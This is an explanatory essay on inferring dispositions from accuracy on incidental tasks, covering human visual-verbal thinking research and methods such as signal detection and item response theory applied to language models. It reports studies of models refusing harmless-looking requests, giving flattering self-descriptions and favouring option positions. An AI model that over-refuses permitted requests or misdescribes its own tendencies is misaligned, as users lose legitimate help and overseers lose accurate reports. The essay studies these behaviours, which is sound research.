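# Inferring a model's dispositions from its performance on incidental tasks

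## What is inferred, and from what

A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave, or to represent information, in one way when other ways are possible. Psychologists sometimes try to infer a person's dispositions from accuracy on a task that is not openly about them, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do the same with image and language models. A memory test might show that someone favours pictures over words. Scores on reading-comprehension passages might show that a language model, a program trained to produce text, favours one charitable cause over another. In both cases, the tester uses the subject's performance to infer how the subject tends to think or what it favours.

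Suppose a woman repeats back two lists of nine digits without a mistake, and the tester concludes that she thinks in words. This conclusion has some support, because most adults seem to hold a list in memory by saying it over silently. They remember fewer items when the words are long or sound alike. *Thinking in Pictures as a Cognitive Account of Autism* (Kunda and Goel, 2010) reviews this evidence and notes that some standard test batteries count memory for numbers and letters towards verbal IQ.

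But the woman may be an expert with the abacus. *Superior digit memory of abacus experts* (2002) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which experts and non-experts held digits in mind for a short delay. The non-experts showed more activity in areas linked to verbal working memory, including Broca's area, which is involved in speech, while the experts showed more in areas linked to visual and spatial working memory. Abacus experts have better short-term memory for digits than other people, so in their case an outstanding score goes with less reliance on words, and the tester's conclusion would be wrong even though the score is correct.

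Equal scores can mislead in the same way. In the n-back task, a subject watches a sequence of items and reports whether the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier. Kunda and Goel found several studies in which autistic and non-autistic participants were equally accurate and fast, and some researchers had concluded that verbal working memory is intact in autism. But in one of these studies, which used letters, the autistic group showed less activity in left-hemisphere areas linked to verbal processing and more in areas linked to vision. That study had only 14 autistic participants, and it relies on the assumption that activity in a brain region shows which process a person is using. Even so, it is enough to show that we can't infer from equal scores alone that two groups used the same method.

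### Ability, preference and the incidental task

The tester in the digit case has mistaken an ability for a disposition. An ability is how well a system can do a task using any means it has. A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. People can state a preference or show it by choosing, or a tester can infer it from something else they do. The three sometimes differ. An incidental task is one whose official purpose is unrelated to the disposition the tester wants to measure. Digit recall is incidental for a tester studying words and pictures, but not for one studying memory.

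There is some evidence that ability and disposition can vary separately in practice. In *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners*, Mayer and Massa (2003) gave 14 measures to 95 college students and used factor analysis to find groups of measures that rise and fall together. They found four groups: general achievement, spatial ability, cognitive style (how people process and represent information) and learning preference (how they like to receive information). A questionnaire on visual and verbal thinking correlated at −0.02 with a timed test of mentally rotating shapes and at 0.10 with a test of imagining folded paper, so students who described themselves as visual thinkers did hardly better on these tests than the rest. However, a shorter questionnaire of the same kind correlated at 0.24 with the paper-folding test, and the four factors together explained only about half of the variance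 in the scores.

### Direct and indirect measures

A direct measure tests the disposition openly, by asking about it or by offering a choice. Mayer and Massa used the Verbalizer-Visualizer Questionnaire, in which test-takers report whether they agree with statements such as "My dreams are extremely vivid". To measure choice, they wrote a short computer lesson on how lightning forms. Each of its five screens had one help button for an annotated picture and another for a glossary, and the program counted how often a student went to the picture first.

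An indirect measure infers the disposition from behaviour on a task about something else. In one test from the same study, the Cognitive Styles Analysis, people judge whether statements are right or wrong and are never asked how they think. Some statements are about whether two things have the same colour, others about whether they belong to the same category. A person who is relatively quick on the colour statements counts as a visualizer.

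Testers infer tendencies from performance because asking people about them has two weaknesses. People may not know their own tendencies. Someone who silently names every picture, for example, may do it too quickly to notice. Or they may know their tendencies but misreport them, perhaps because one answer sounds more flattering. Warford and Kunda (2018), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Visual and Verbal Thinking Styles*, point out that introspective questionnaires often have poor reliability and validity. In their pilot study, most participants scored as visual on the questionnaire but leaned verbal in digit recall. Offering a choice removes the need for introspection, but subjects can still see what the choice is about and may choose in order to make an impression.

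A language model's account of its own tendencies can be wrong even if the model isn't concealing anything. The account is more text from the same system, and it may not match what the system does elsewhere. Developers may also have trained the model to give a particular account.

An indirect measure can still be wrong. In Mayer and Massa's data, the Cognitive Styles Analysis correlated at only 0.02 with the Verbalizer-Visualizer Questionnaire, and they concluded that their results did not validate the Analysis as a test of cognitive style. A disagreement between a direct and an indirect measure does not by itself show which one is wrong.

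### Two conditions on the task

Research on autism provides the conditions for a usable indirect test. Some autistic people report that they think in pictures. Temple Grandin, a professor of animal science, has written that she translates words into something like films. Kunda and Goel turned such reports into a testable hypothesis. They assumed that most people can use both visual and verbal representations, and proposed that some autistic people are disposed to use the visual ones.

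The obvious test would be to look for high scores on visual tasks and low scores on verbal tasks. Kunda and Goel reject it, because "verbal task" is ambiguous. It can mean a task that nobody can solve without words, or a task that most people happen to solve with words. Their examples make the difference plain:

- Deciding which of two very similar shades of red matches a target takes visual comparison. Words are too coarse.
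- Deciding whether "shoe" or "now" rhymes with "too" takes the sounds of the words. A picture of a shoe is no help.
- Deciding whether a red or a green patch matches a red target works either way. One can compare the hues, or think "red" and look for the red one.

A low score on the rhyming task would be weak evidence of a disposition to think in pictures, since a person who fails may not be using any relevant representation. A task is informative when most people solve it with words but someone could also solve it with pictures.

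Warford and Kunda base two conditions on this analysis. The task must be solvable equally well with either kind of representation, and the results must include a pattern, beyond overall accuracy, that shows which kind the subject used.

The rhyming task shows what goes wrong without the first condition. A person who habitually thinks in pictures can still sound out three short words when there is no other way to do the task. She gets full marks, and a tester who treats the score as a sign of style calls her a verbal thinker, although it measured her ability to rhyme.

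The task with the red and green patches meets the first condition, because people can do it in different ways, but fails the second, because their scores don't differ. One person compares hues, another compares color names, and both get twenty out of twenty.

The first condition requires that both ways work equally well, while Kunda and Goel's original analysis required only that both be possible. The difference matters because if pictures work badly, a person inclined to use them has a reason to switch to words for the occasion. If they don't switch, they get a lower score that looks like a lack of ability. One way to check whether the methods work equally well is to instruct people to use each in turn and compare their results, and Warford and Kunda cite evidence that people can follow such instructions. The answer may still hold only for the people tested, since a visual method that works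 very well for an abacus expert may be useless for a beginner.

For the woman with the nine digits, a second marker could come from dual-task interference, the loss of accuracy when a second task competes for the same mental resources. Warford and Kunda had participants recall digits during a visual task, marking a path through a printed maze, and during a verbal task, marking which pairs of letters rhyme. Suppose the woman recalls nine sequences out of ten with no second task, eight during the maze and four during the rhyming. She loses one sequence to the visual task and five to the verbal task, and the difference of four suggests that she holds the digits as words.

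Now suppose another person also starts at nine and falls to five with either the maze or the rhyming. His total loss is larger, eight sequences against six, but the difference between his losses is zero. He may be using both kinds of representation, or he may just be bad at doing two things at once. The difference between the losses therefore bears on how someone does the main task, while the total mostly reflects how well he copes with two tasks together. The calculation also assumes that the maze and the rhyming are about equally demanding, which Warford and Kunda describe as hard to arrange. If the rhyming were harder, almost everyone would look like a verbal thinker.

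A marker of this kind can appear only if performance starts high enough to fall noticeably. Someone who recalls only one sequence in ten to begin with can lose at most one, whatever the second task is, so the absence of a large loss means very little.

A marker can come from the main task itself. In sentence-picture verification, a subject reads a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus" and then reports whether a picture matches it. Most people take longer to process a negative sentence in words than an affirmative one. Someone who keeps the sentence as words should therefore be slower to judge the picture after a negative sentence, while someone who has already turned it into a mental image should take the same time after either kind.

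Suppose a language model's preference between two charities is inferred from how well it answers questions about passages on each. The passages and questions must be equally hard for a system with no preference between the charities. Otherwise, a gap in the scores may only reflect harder reading. Even when the difficulty is equal, further evidence is needed that the gap comes from a preference, because the model could also do worse on one charity's passages if it knows less about the subject.

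### Three meanings of "visual thinker"

Even a good marker may not show what kind of tendency it has detected. Warford and Kunda, drawing on earlier work on mental imagery, distinguish three things people mean when they call someone a visual thinker. The person may be able to use visual representations on demand, may temporarily prefer them, or may use them habitually over the long term. An architect who can picture a building whenever a client asks, but otherwise thinks in sentences, is a visual thinker only in the first sense.

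Only a long-term habit is a disposition in the full sense, and some tests are better suited to finding one than others. Sentence-picture verification gives no particular advantage to words or images, so Warford and Kunda regard it as closer to a measure of preference. A dual-task experiment tests whether people can change their method under strain. Someone who keeps using words during the rhyming task, and does badly, may favour words or may be unable to switch away from them. Someone who does well may have switched to images because the rhyming task interfered with using words, in which case the result hides the habit the experiment was meant to find.

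The same three meanings apply to a language model. It may be able to solve a geometry problem with coordinates when the prompt requires them. It may keep using coordinates for the rest of one conversation because an earlier message set the pattern. Or it may use them by default in new conversations, even when the prompts are worded differently. Only the last resembles a habit, and we can't distinguish it from the other two with a single prompt.

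### From a score to a disposition

An inference from accuracy to a general disposition passes through four points:

score → way of doing the task → disposition on this task → disposition in general

Each step in the inference needs its own evidence. Inferring how a subject did the task from its score requires a second marker and a score that can be trusted. A subject who tends to answer "yes" whatever the question can produce a misleading pattern of right and wrong answers, so researchers separate sensitivity (how well a subject tells two kinds of item apart) from criterion (how readily the subject gives one answer rather than the other).

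Inferring a disposition from this task requires evidence that the subject was free to work differently and would do the same again without prompting. Small details of procedure can change how a subject works. Kunda and Goel describe a picture-recall experiment in which the length of the pictures' names affected autistic children less than other children, a sign that they relied less on silent naming. When the children had to label the pictures aloud, the effect of length grew. The instruction had apparently pushed them towards words, so results from the labelling version alone would have reflected the instruction more than the children's own tendencies.

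The last arrow depends on agreement across different tasks, and the human evidence for that is discouraging. Fogarty and Burton gave 154 adults two questionnaires on thinking style and a sentence-verification task, along with tests of spatial and verbal ability. The measures of processing preference had little in common, and scores varied far more with the method of testing than with any underlying trait. Fogarty and Burton suggest that none of the measures captures processing preferences adequately. Warford and Kunda raise the possibility that people develop separate dispositions for separate classes of task. A thinking style would then be a profile with an entry for each class. If so, the woman who holds nine digits as words may still do arithmetic in images, and a tester would have to test her arithmetic separately.

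## Response bias and how to separate it from accuracy

Response bias is a tendency to give one answer (yes, the first option, a certain label) whatever the question. A tester has to know how much of a score comes from this bias before inferring from the score how someone did a task. Suppose two people look at 100 pictures and 100 printed words. Later they hear the name of each item and say whether they first saw it as a picture or as a word. Person A says "picture" to 90 of the pictures and 40 of the words. Person B says "picture" to 60 of the pictures and 10 of the words.

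A is right about 90% of the pictures and 60% of the words, while B is right about 60% of the pictures and 90% of the words. But A said "picture" 130 times and B only 70 times. If two people have the same memory, the one who says "picture" more often will be right about more of the pictures and wrong about more of the words, so these scores don't show that A and B have opposite strengths.

### Signal detection theory

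Psychologists can separate A's memory from A's answering habits with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item gives the subject some amount of evidence, in this case how picture-like the memory of it is. Pictures give more of this evidence than words on average, but some words leave a more picture-like memory than some pictures do. The subject says "picture" whenever the evidence is above a threshold.

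The tester needs two numbers from the results. The hit rate, H, is the share of pictures that the subject calls pictures. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of words that the subject calls pictures. From these the tester calculates sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion p to the point on the standard normal (bell) curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The conversion is useful because equal differences in percentages don't represent equal differences in evidence. Going from 90% to 99% takes a shift of 1.04 on the curve, while going from 50% to 59% takes only 0.23.

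Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from pictures and the average evidence from words, in units of the spread of the evidence. The criterion, c, is the distance between the subject's threshold and the midpoint of those two averages. The subject says "picture" readily when c is negative and reluctantly when it is positive.

For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about −0.51. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives the same d′ and a c of about +0.51. The two people are equally good at telling pictures from words and differ only in how readily they say "picture".

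Two language models can have similar accuracy but different response biases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on When2Call, a test of whether a model calls an external tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on examples that need a tool call and its accuracy on those that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

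The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses a log-linear correction to avoid this. The usual version adds half a response to each count and one item to each total, so 15 out of 15 becomes 15.5 out of 16. The corrected value depends on the length of the test. A subject who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.7 with 15 items of each kind and about 5.2 with 100, so two nearly perfect subjects may differ in d′ only because one took a longer test.

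The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. Researchers can check this by measuring H and F at several levels of caution and plotting z(H) against z(F). If the variation is equal, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. It found slopes of 0.52 to 0.63 in models trained to follow instructions, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory.

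With a slope as low as 0.6, the simple d′ changes with the criterion. A subject might have an H of 67% and an F of 10% when cautious, and 85% and 40% when less cautious. The evidence is the same, but the formula gives a d′ of 1.72 for the cautious answers and 1.29 for the less cautious ones. A tester who suspects unequal spreads therefore has to fit the whole line rather than rely on one pair of rates.

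### What a criterion can mean

A's criterion of −0.51 shows a lean towards answering "picture", even when the item was a word. A may have imagined many of the words on first reading them, which is what a tester searching for visual thinkers would want to find. But if the question was "Did you see it as a picture?", the same number could come from a habit of saying yes.

The tester can find out by reversing the question and asking, "Did you see it as a word?" If A leans towards "picture", A should now say yes to 10 of the pictures and 60 of the words, because the judgements are the same but the answers are reversed. If A leans towards "yes", A should say yes to 40 of the pictures and 90 of the words. To compare the two versions, the tester counts each "no" to the reversed question as a "picture" response. If A leans towards "picture", c is then −0.51 in both versions. If A leans towards "yes",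 c is −0.51 in the original version and +0.51 in the reversed one.

Many people will have both tendencies. The average of the two criteria estimates the lean towards "picture", and half the difference estimates the lean towards an answer word. If A's criterion were −0.51 in the original version and −0.11 in the reversed one, the average would be −0.31 and half the difference would be −0.20. A would then tend to say yes, but would lean somewhat more strongly towards "picture".

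Dong and colleagues did this with language models. In their test, a model reads about a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and answers whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule calculates how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation, on a scale from −3 to +3, and the right answer is yes if the value is above zero. The researchers estimate the point on this scale at which the model answers yes half the time. Of the 21 models whose point they could locate well, 18 answered yes less often than the rule justified.

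Frequent "no" answers could reflect caution about acting or a preference for the word "no", so the researchers gave 16 of the models three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Twelve remained cautious. Five of these said yes to only 19–36% of the questions about whether using the tool was wise, but to 75–90% of the questions about whether it was unwise or a mistake. The other four of the 16 mostly said no in both cases. One of them, GLM-4-32B, had a threshold of +2.56 in the original wording, which splits into −0.86 for the evidence and +3.42 for a preference for "no". Without that preference, it would have been slightly too ready to approve a tool. The researchers checked the method on a model that returns a probability instead of a word and found almost no answer preference (−0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24).

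Even if A still leans towards "picture" after the reversal, this may not show how A thinks. A might have reasons unrelated to mental images, such as believing that the list had more pictures than words or following a rule of guessing "picture" when unsure.

A's results could also arise without a low threshold. Suppose A would normally classify 90% of each kind of item correctly, giving an H of 0.90, an F of 0.10, a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Now suppose A forms images of the words while reading them, which makes the memories of the words more picture-like. False alarms rise to 40% while hits stay at 90%, so d′ falls to 1.53 and c falls to −0.51. A's threshold hasn't moved, but c has changed because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint has moved.

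In this case the disposition has lowered d′ as well as c, and a tester who treats d′ as pure ability would conclude that A has a mediocre memory. The tester could distinguish imagery from a guessing rule by comparing words that are easy to picture, such as "lemon", with words that are hard to picture, such as "theory". Imagery should produce more false alarms on words like "lemon". A rule of guessing "picture" when unsure should affect both kinds about equally, if A remembers them equally well.

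### How stable the criterion is

A disposition should last from one occasion to the next, but a language model's criterion changes easily. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how 13 models responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The criterion was higher in all 13 models when the prompt emphasised answering than when it emphasised refusing, with averages of 0.55 and 0.30. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors did not account for, but only 8% of the variation in sensitivity.

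The 13 models included three leading ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), but each was tested on only 28–30 requests, so their results are rough. Sensitivity and criterion both varied far more between models than between prompts. This suggests that a model may have a typical readiness to refuse, which the prompt raises or lowers.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments that deliberately changed models' response bias. In the 14 comparisons where the rates had room to change, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity shifted in only three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. Dong and colleagues found that the criterion may not carry over to another task either. Across 18 models, the threshold for approving tools such as humidifiers was practically uncorrelated (−0.01)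 with the criterion for calling software on When2Call, although sensitivity on the two tests correlated at 0.67.

### Option position and option label

A tester can avoid a bias towards "yes" or "no" by having the subject choose between several options. But the subject can also favour an option because of its position or its label, if it has one.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the MMLU exam questions, they moved every correct answer to the same position. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo, a stronger model, ranged from 60.9% when the correct answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

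A bias this large could invalidate an incidental test of preference. Suppose a tester writes reading-comprehension questions about two charities and happens to put most of the correct answers at A for the first charity and at D for the second. Llama-30B could score up to 27 points higher on questions about the first charity, and the tester might mistake this for a preference.

An option's letter usually matches its position, with B in second place. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, and in another test by removing the letters. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that held the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of its bias came from the letters. Some other models, including Llama-30B,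 still strongly preferred certain positions without letters.

Two obvious remedies did not reduce the spread much. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly raised the spread slightly, to 6.1. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the spread only to 4.5.

These are old models, and on some tests more recent ones show no measurable bias. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared results with original and shuffled answer options on 1,037 practice questions for the Law School Admission Test, an entrance exam for American law schools. For the strongest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, results changed on only 0.5–6.2% of the questions after shuffling. For small models, results changed on 25–30%, but they gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which looks more like inconsistency than a preference for a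 position.

A high score can also hide a bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options. It shows that accuracy limits the share of questions on which a model's choice can change with the order. That share can't exceed the number of options times the error rate, because a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one rotation. With four options and 98% accuracy, the limit is 8%.

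Models that scored higher changed their choices less often, with a correlation of −0.95. Changes were most common where a model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, which suggests that order matters mainly when the model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes Tamba's test of four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a bias to be detected.

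A model that shows no position bias on an easy exam may still show it on a question with no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between five policies in nuclear crises and put the policies in random order each time. A model with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. Across 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the first position 22.1% of the time and the others between 18.8% and 20.0%. The difference is small but much too large to be chance in a sample this size. Randomising the order over that many answers kept the bias from favouring any one policy, but in a single fixed order it could easily be mistaken for a slight preference for the first policy.

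### Yes-saying, wording and irrelevant changes

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements whatever they believe, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for this and four other survey biases, using opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each question in 2,578 pairs. To test for acquiescence, they reworded questions that had two options. For example, a question asking whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?"

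Six of the nine models moved significantly towards agreement, by between 1.9 and 18.5 points. Llama 2 13b moved 11.9 points the other way, and two models showed no clear change. The models were even less consistent when the researchers asked whether society should "forbid" something instead of "allow" it. People are usually more reluctant to say they would forbid something than to say they wouldn't allow it. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted 25 points in the same direction as people, while the three base Llama 2 models shifted 42–60 points in the opposite direction.

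The same study included changes that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors. Every model reacted significantly to at least some of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading "Wouldn't you agree" wording moved answers by 5.5 points, random typing errors by 11.7 points, and jumbled letters within words by as much as 28.7. A shift of five points after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence of acquiescence in this model. To interpret the shift, the tester needs to compare it with the effect of a change that shouldn't matter.

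*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the same question with other models and tasks in English, German and Polish. Rephrasing questions as yes/no questions significantly changed the answers in all three languages, but such a change need not be towards "yes". Some models in Dong and colleagues' study strongly preferred "no", and a correction that assumed yes-saying would have made those models' results worse.

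### Socially desirable answers

A subject may also give the answer that sounds best. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of personality and value tests on models, cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models described themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic than their other answers would suggest. It also cites a study in which models avoided less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them when the prompt raised the topic indirectly.

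Response bias is hard to measure because a flattering self-description may be accurate. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada and Furukawa (2026) addressed this by having nine models play characters whose personalities the researchers had set, so they knew which answers would be accurate. On ordinary questionnaires, where the model rates how well each statement fits, all the scores showed a large bias towards desirable answers. The researchers then paired similarly flattering statements about different traits and asked the models which fitted better and by how much. This greatly reduced the bias, and the answers still largely matched the characters.

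An incidental task should leave less room for this bias because it doesn't ask for a self-description, but it may still leave some. Suppose one passage is about a charity whose vaccination programme failed, and the correct answer to a question is that the charity wasted most of its money. A model that tends to avoid harsh statements about charities may get this wrong. If the passages about another charity contain no bad news, the model will score higher on those, and the tester may infer a preference that doesn't exist. Matching the passages for how flattering their correct answers are would be the equivalent of Okada and Furukawa's pairs.

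### Counterbalancing and averaging over orders

The simplest protection against position and label bias is counterbalancing, which means putting the correct answer in each position equally often. For the two charities, a quarter of the correct answers about each would be at A, a quarter at B, and so on. A bias toward A then affects accuracy on both charities equally, provided the bias is equally strong for both. If a model defaults to A more often when reading about one charity, its accuracy on that charity will still be lower, and the tester can see why only by counting the letters chosen for each charity separately.

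Counterbalancing also leaves each answer as biased as it was. To correct single answers, the tester can ask the same question with its options in several orders and average the probability that the model gives to each option's content. Four options have 24 orders, so testers often use cyclic permutation, which needs only four because it rotates the list so that each option appears once under each label. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a result in which this raised accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 points. It argues that changing the order is the only workable remedy when a company's service returns text without probabilities.

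Averaging works only if the biases cancel over the orders used. Rotating the list cancels label and position biases, but most options keep the same neighbours. If a model is more likely to choose an option that follows an absurd one, rotation will mostly preserve that advantage.

An answer that no longer changes isn't necessarily right. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse and removed about a third of the cases in which the answer changed, but partly by making the model choose the same wrong option each time. A stable wrong answer still counts as an error when someone measures a preference from accuracy, and that error may have nothing to do with the topic.

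Changing the order of the options doesn't help if the wording of the correct one reveals that it is correct. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions. It put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, and the average success rate stayed within 0.022 of the rate for the original order, so the models were recognising something in the options themselves. If the questions about one charity have more obvious answers than those about another, a tester can average over every possible order and still find a false preference.

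### Subtracting a baseline

A tester can also estimate a bias and remove it, rather than cancel it. In the content-free version of this method, often called calibration, the tester replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.70 and option B 0.30 on a real question, and 0.60 and 0.40 on the empty one. The tester divides each answer's probability on the real question by its probability on the empty one, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. (With log probabilities, the tester subtracts instead of dividing.) If the model had given A only 0.55 on the real question, the corrected answer would have been B.

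This assumes that the model has the same bias when the question is empty as when it is real. That is doubtful, since an empty question is unlike almost anything else in the test, and Ok and colleagues note earlier findings that content-free estimates can make results worse. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates the bias from real questions instead. It assumes that

observed probability of a label ∝ bias towards the label × belief in the option's content

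The tester rotates the options on a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, so that every option appears under every label. Averaging the logarithms of the model's probabilities for each label then evens out its beliefs about the options and leaves its bias toward each label. The tester divides this bias out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions, which need only one order each.

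PriDe depends on the bias being similar across questions and on the model's belief not changing with the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues found that a bias estimate from one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

Ok and colleagues explain why this correction and averaging can seem equally good while doing different things. A common measure of label bias is the spread of the letters chosen. When each option appears equally often in each position, this spread equals the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly the chosen letters are distributed on those questions. A spread of 0.02 could come from a model that changes its choice on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.05, or from one that changes on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. Dividing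 out the bias mainly makes the letters more even and leaves almost as many changing answers, while averaging over opposite orders mainly reduces the number of changing answers. The spread alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

Subtracting the baseline can also mislead when the labels have meanings. In the memory test, the two answers are "picture" and "word". A model that answers "picture" to an empty question may be biased towards that word, or it may have the tendency the tester wants to measure, and the subtraction removes both. The method is safer when the labels are arbitrary letters that change from item to item.

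### Reversed items

Reversing the question separates a preference about the content from a preference for answering "yes" or "no", but this relies on subjects understanding both versions equally well. "Is using the tool a mistake?" may be harder to answer than "Is it wise?", and a subject who loses track of what each answer means will seem to favour "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues found their reversed wordings noisier than the original. For two of the 16 models, none of the three wordings gave a usable estimate.

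The two versions also have to mean the same thing. The "forbid" questions in Tjuatja and colleagues' study show how hard this is, because a word can have connotations beyond its logical meaning. Using several reversed wordings, as Dong and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on any one of them.

Reversing a question does not correct for socially desirable answers. A model that tends to give generous-sounding answers can say yes to "Do you care about the poor?" and no to "Are you indifferent to the poor?" The two answers agree, which a tester could easily take as proof of sincerity. Reversal also does not remove a rule such as "guess picture when unsure", since the subject can follow it under either question.

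### Process dissociation

When two tendencies can produce the same answer, process dissociation estimates the strength of each by comparing items on which they agree with items on which they conflict. Psychologists have used it on moral dilemmas about harming one person. A utilitarian tendency favours whatever does the most good overall, while a deontological tendency rejects the harmful act in itself. The two conflict when the harm would save many lives, but both favour rejecting it when it would achieve very little.

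In the usual model, the utilitarian tendency decides a case with probability U. If it doesn't, the deontological tendency decides it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting it are therefore:

when the tendencies agree: U + (1 − U)D

when they conflict: (1 − U)D

U is the rate of rejecting harm when the tendencies agree minus the rate when they conflict, and D is the rate for conflicts divided by (1 − U). Suppose Cora rejects the harm in 90% of the cases where the tendencies agree and 50% of the cases where they conflict, while Dan rejects it in 60% and 20%. Dan accepts the life-saving harm far more often, so he would score as more utilitarian on an ordinary questionnaire. But U is 0.40 for both, while D is 0.83 for Cora and 0.33 for Dan, so Dan just objects less to causing harm.

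The distinction has mattered in research on reasoning because earlier studies had linked good reasoning to utilitarian answers, which could also come from a weaker reaction to harm. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2021) reports eight studies in which reasoning ability and a reflective style of thinking were associated with a stronger preference for utilitarian solutions but not with concern about harm. The way a question is asked can also change one tendency without changing the other. *More Utilitarian or Less Deontological?* (2026) found a stronger utilitarian tendency when people did a matching task than when they chose between options or rated them, with no increase in the deontological tendency.

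The same calculation could help with the charities. A model reads a passage and says whether it supports a claim that flatters the charity. When the passage supports the claim, the evidence and any preference for the charity both favour "yes". When it doesn't, they conflict. If the model accepts 90% of the supported claims and 30% of the unsupported ones, the evidence decides the answer 60% of the time (0.90 − 0.30). The apparent preference for the charity is 0.30 divided by the remaining 0.40, or 0.75.

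This result assumes that the model uses the evidence first and its preference only when the evidence hasn't settled the question. It also assumes that the evidence is equally strong for true and false claims, and that the model says no when it has neither evidence nor a preference to go on. If the model has a habit of saying yes in such cases, the habit raises its acceptance of true and false claims in the same way a preference would, and the 0.75 includes the habit's full effect.

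The tester can estimate the habit of saying yes by adding equally difficult claims about a charity towards which the model has no known leaning. If the model accepts 70% of the true claims about that charity and 10% of the false ones, evidence again determines 60% of the answers, but the figure for preference is only 0.25. Some of the original 0.75 therefore probably came from the habit, and only the difference between the two charities is evidence of a preference.

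## A formula that estimates a disposition from right and wrong answers

Even when a tester has dealt with response bias, the number of correct answers is a poor estimate of a disposition, because questions differ in difficulty and in what kind of subject fails them. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, accounts for these differences by describing each question, or item, separately.

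### The standard formula for ability

A common version of the theory gives the chance that a subject answers an item correctly as:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number θ (theta) is the subject's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a subject succeeds half the time, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. If b is 1, a subject with an ability of 2 succeeds 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% of the time when a is 2.

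*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this formula to score language models. One practical advantage over plain accuracy, according to the paper, is that the formula gives less weight to items with low discrimination, many of which turned out to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

In this formula, a higher θ always raises the chance of success. That makes sense for an ability, since being better at arithmetic doesn't make anyone worse at easy sums, but not for a disposition such as caution. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, so a reckless subject fails by choosing the $500 gamble and an overcautious one fails by taking the $10.

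Safety tests on real models show the same problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting the response each benchmark rewards as correct. Across 134 models, scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more tends to do better on the first two tests and worse on the third, so a single scale on which more caution is always better can't describe all three.

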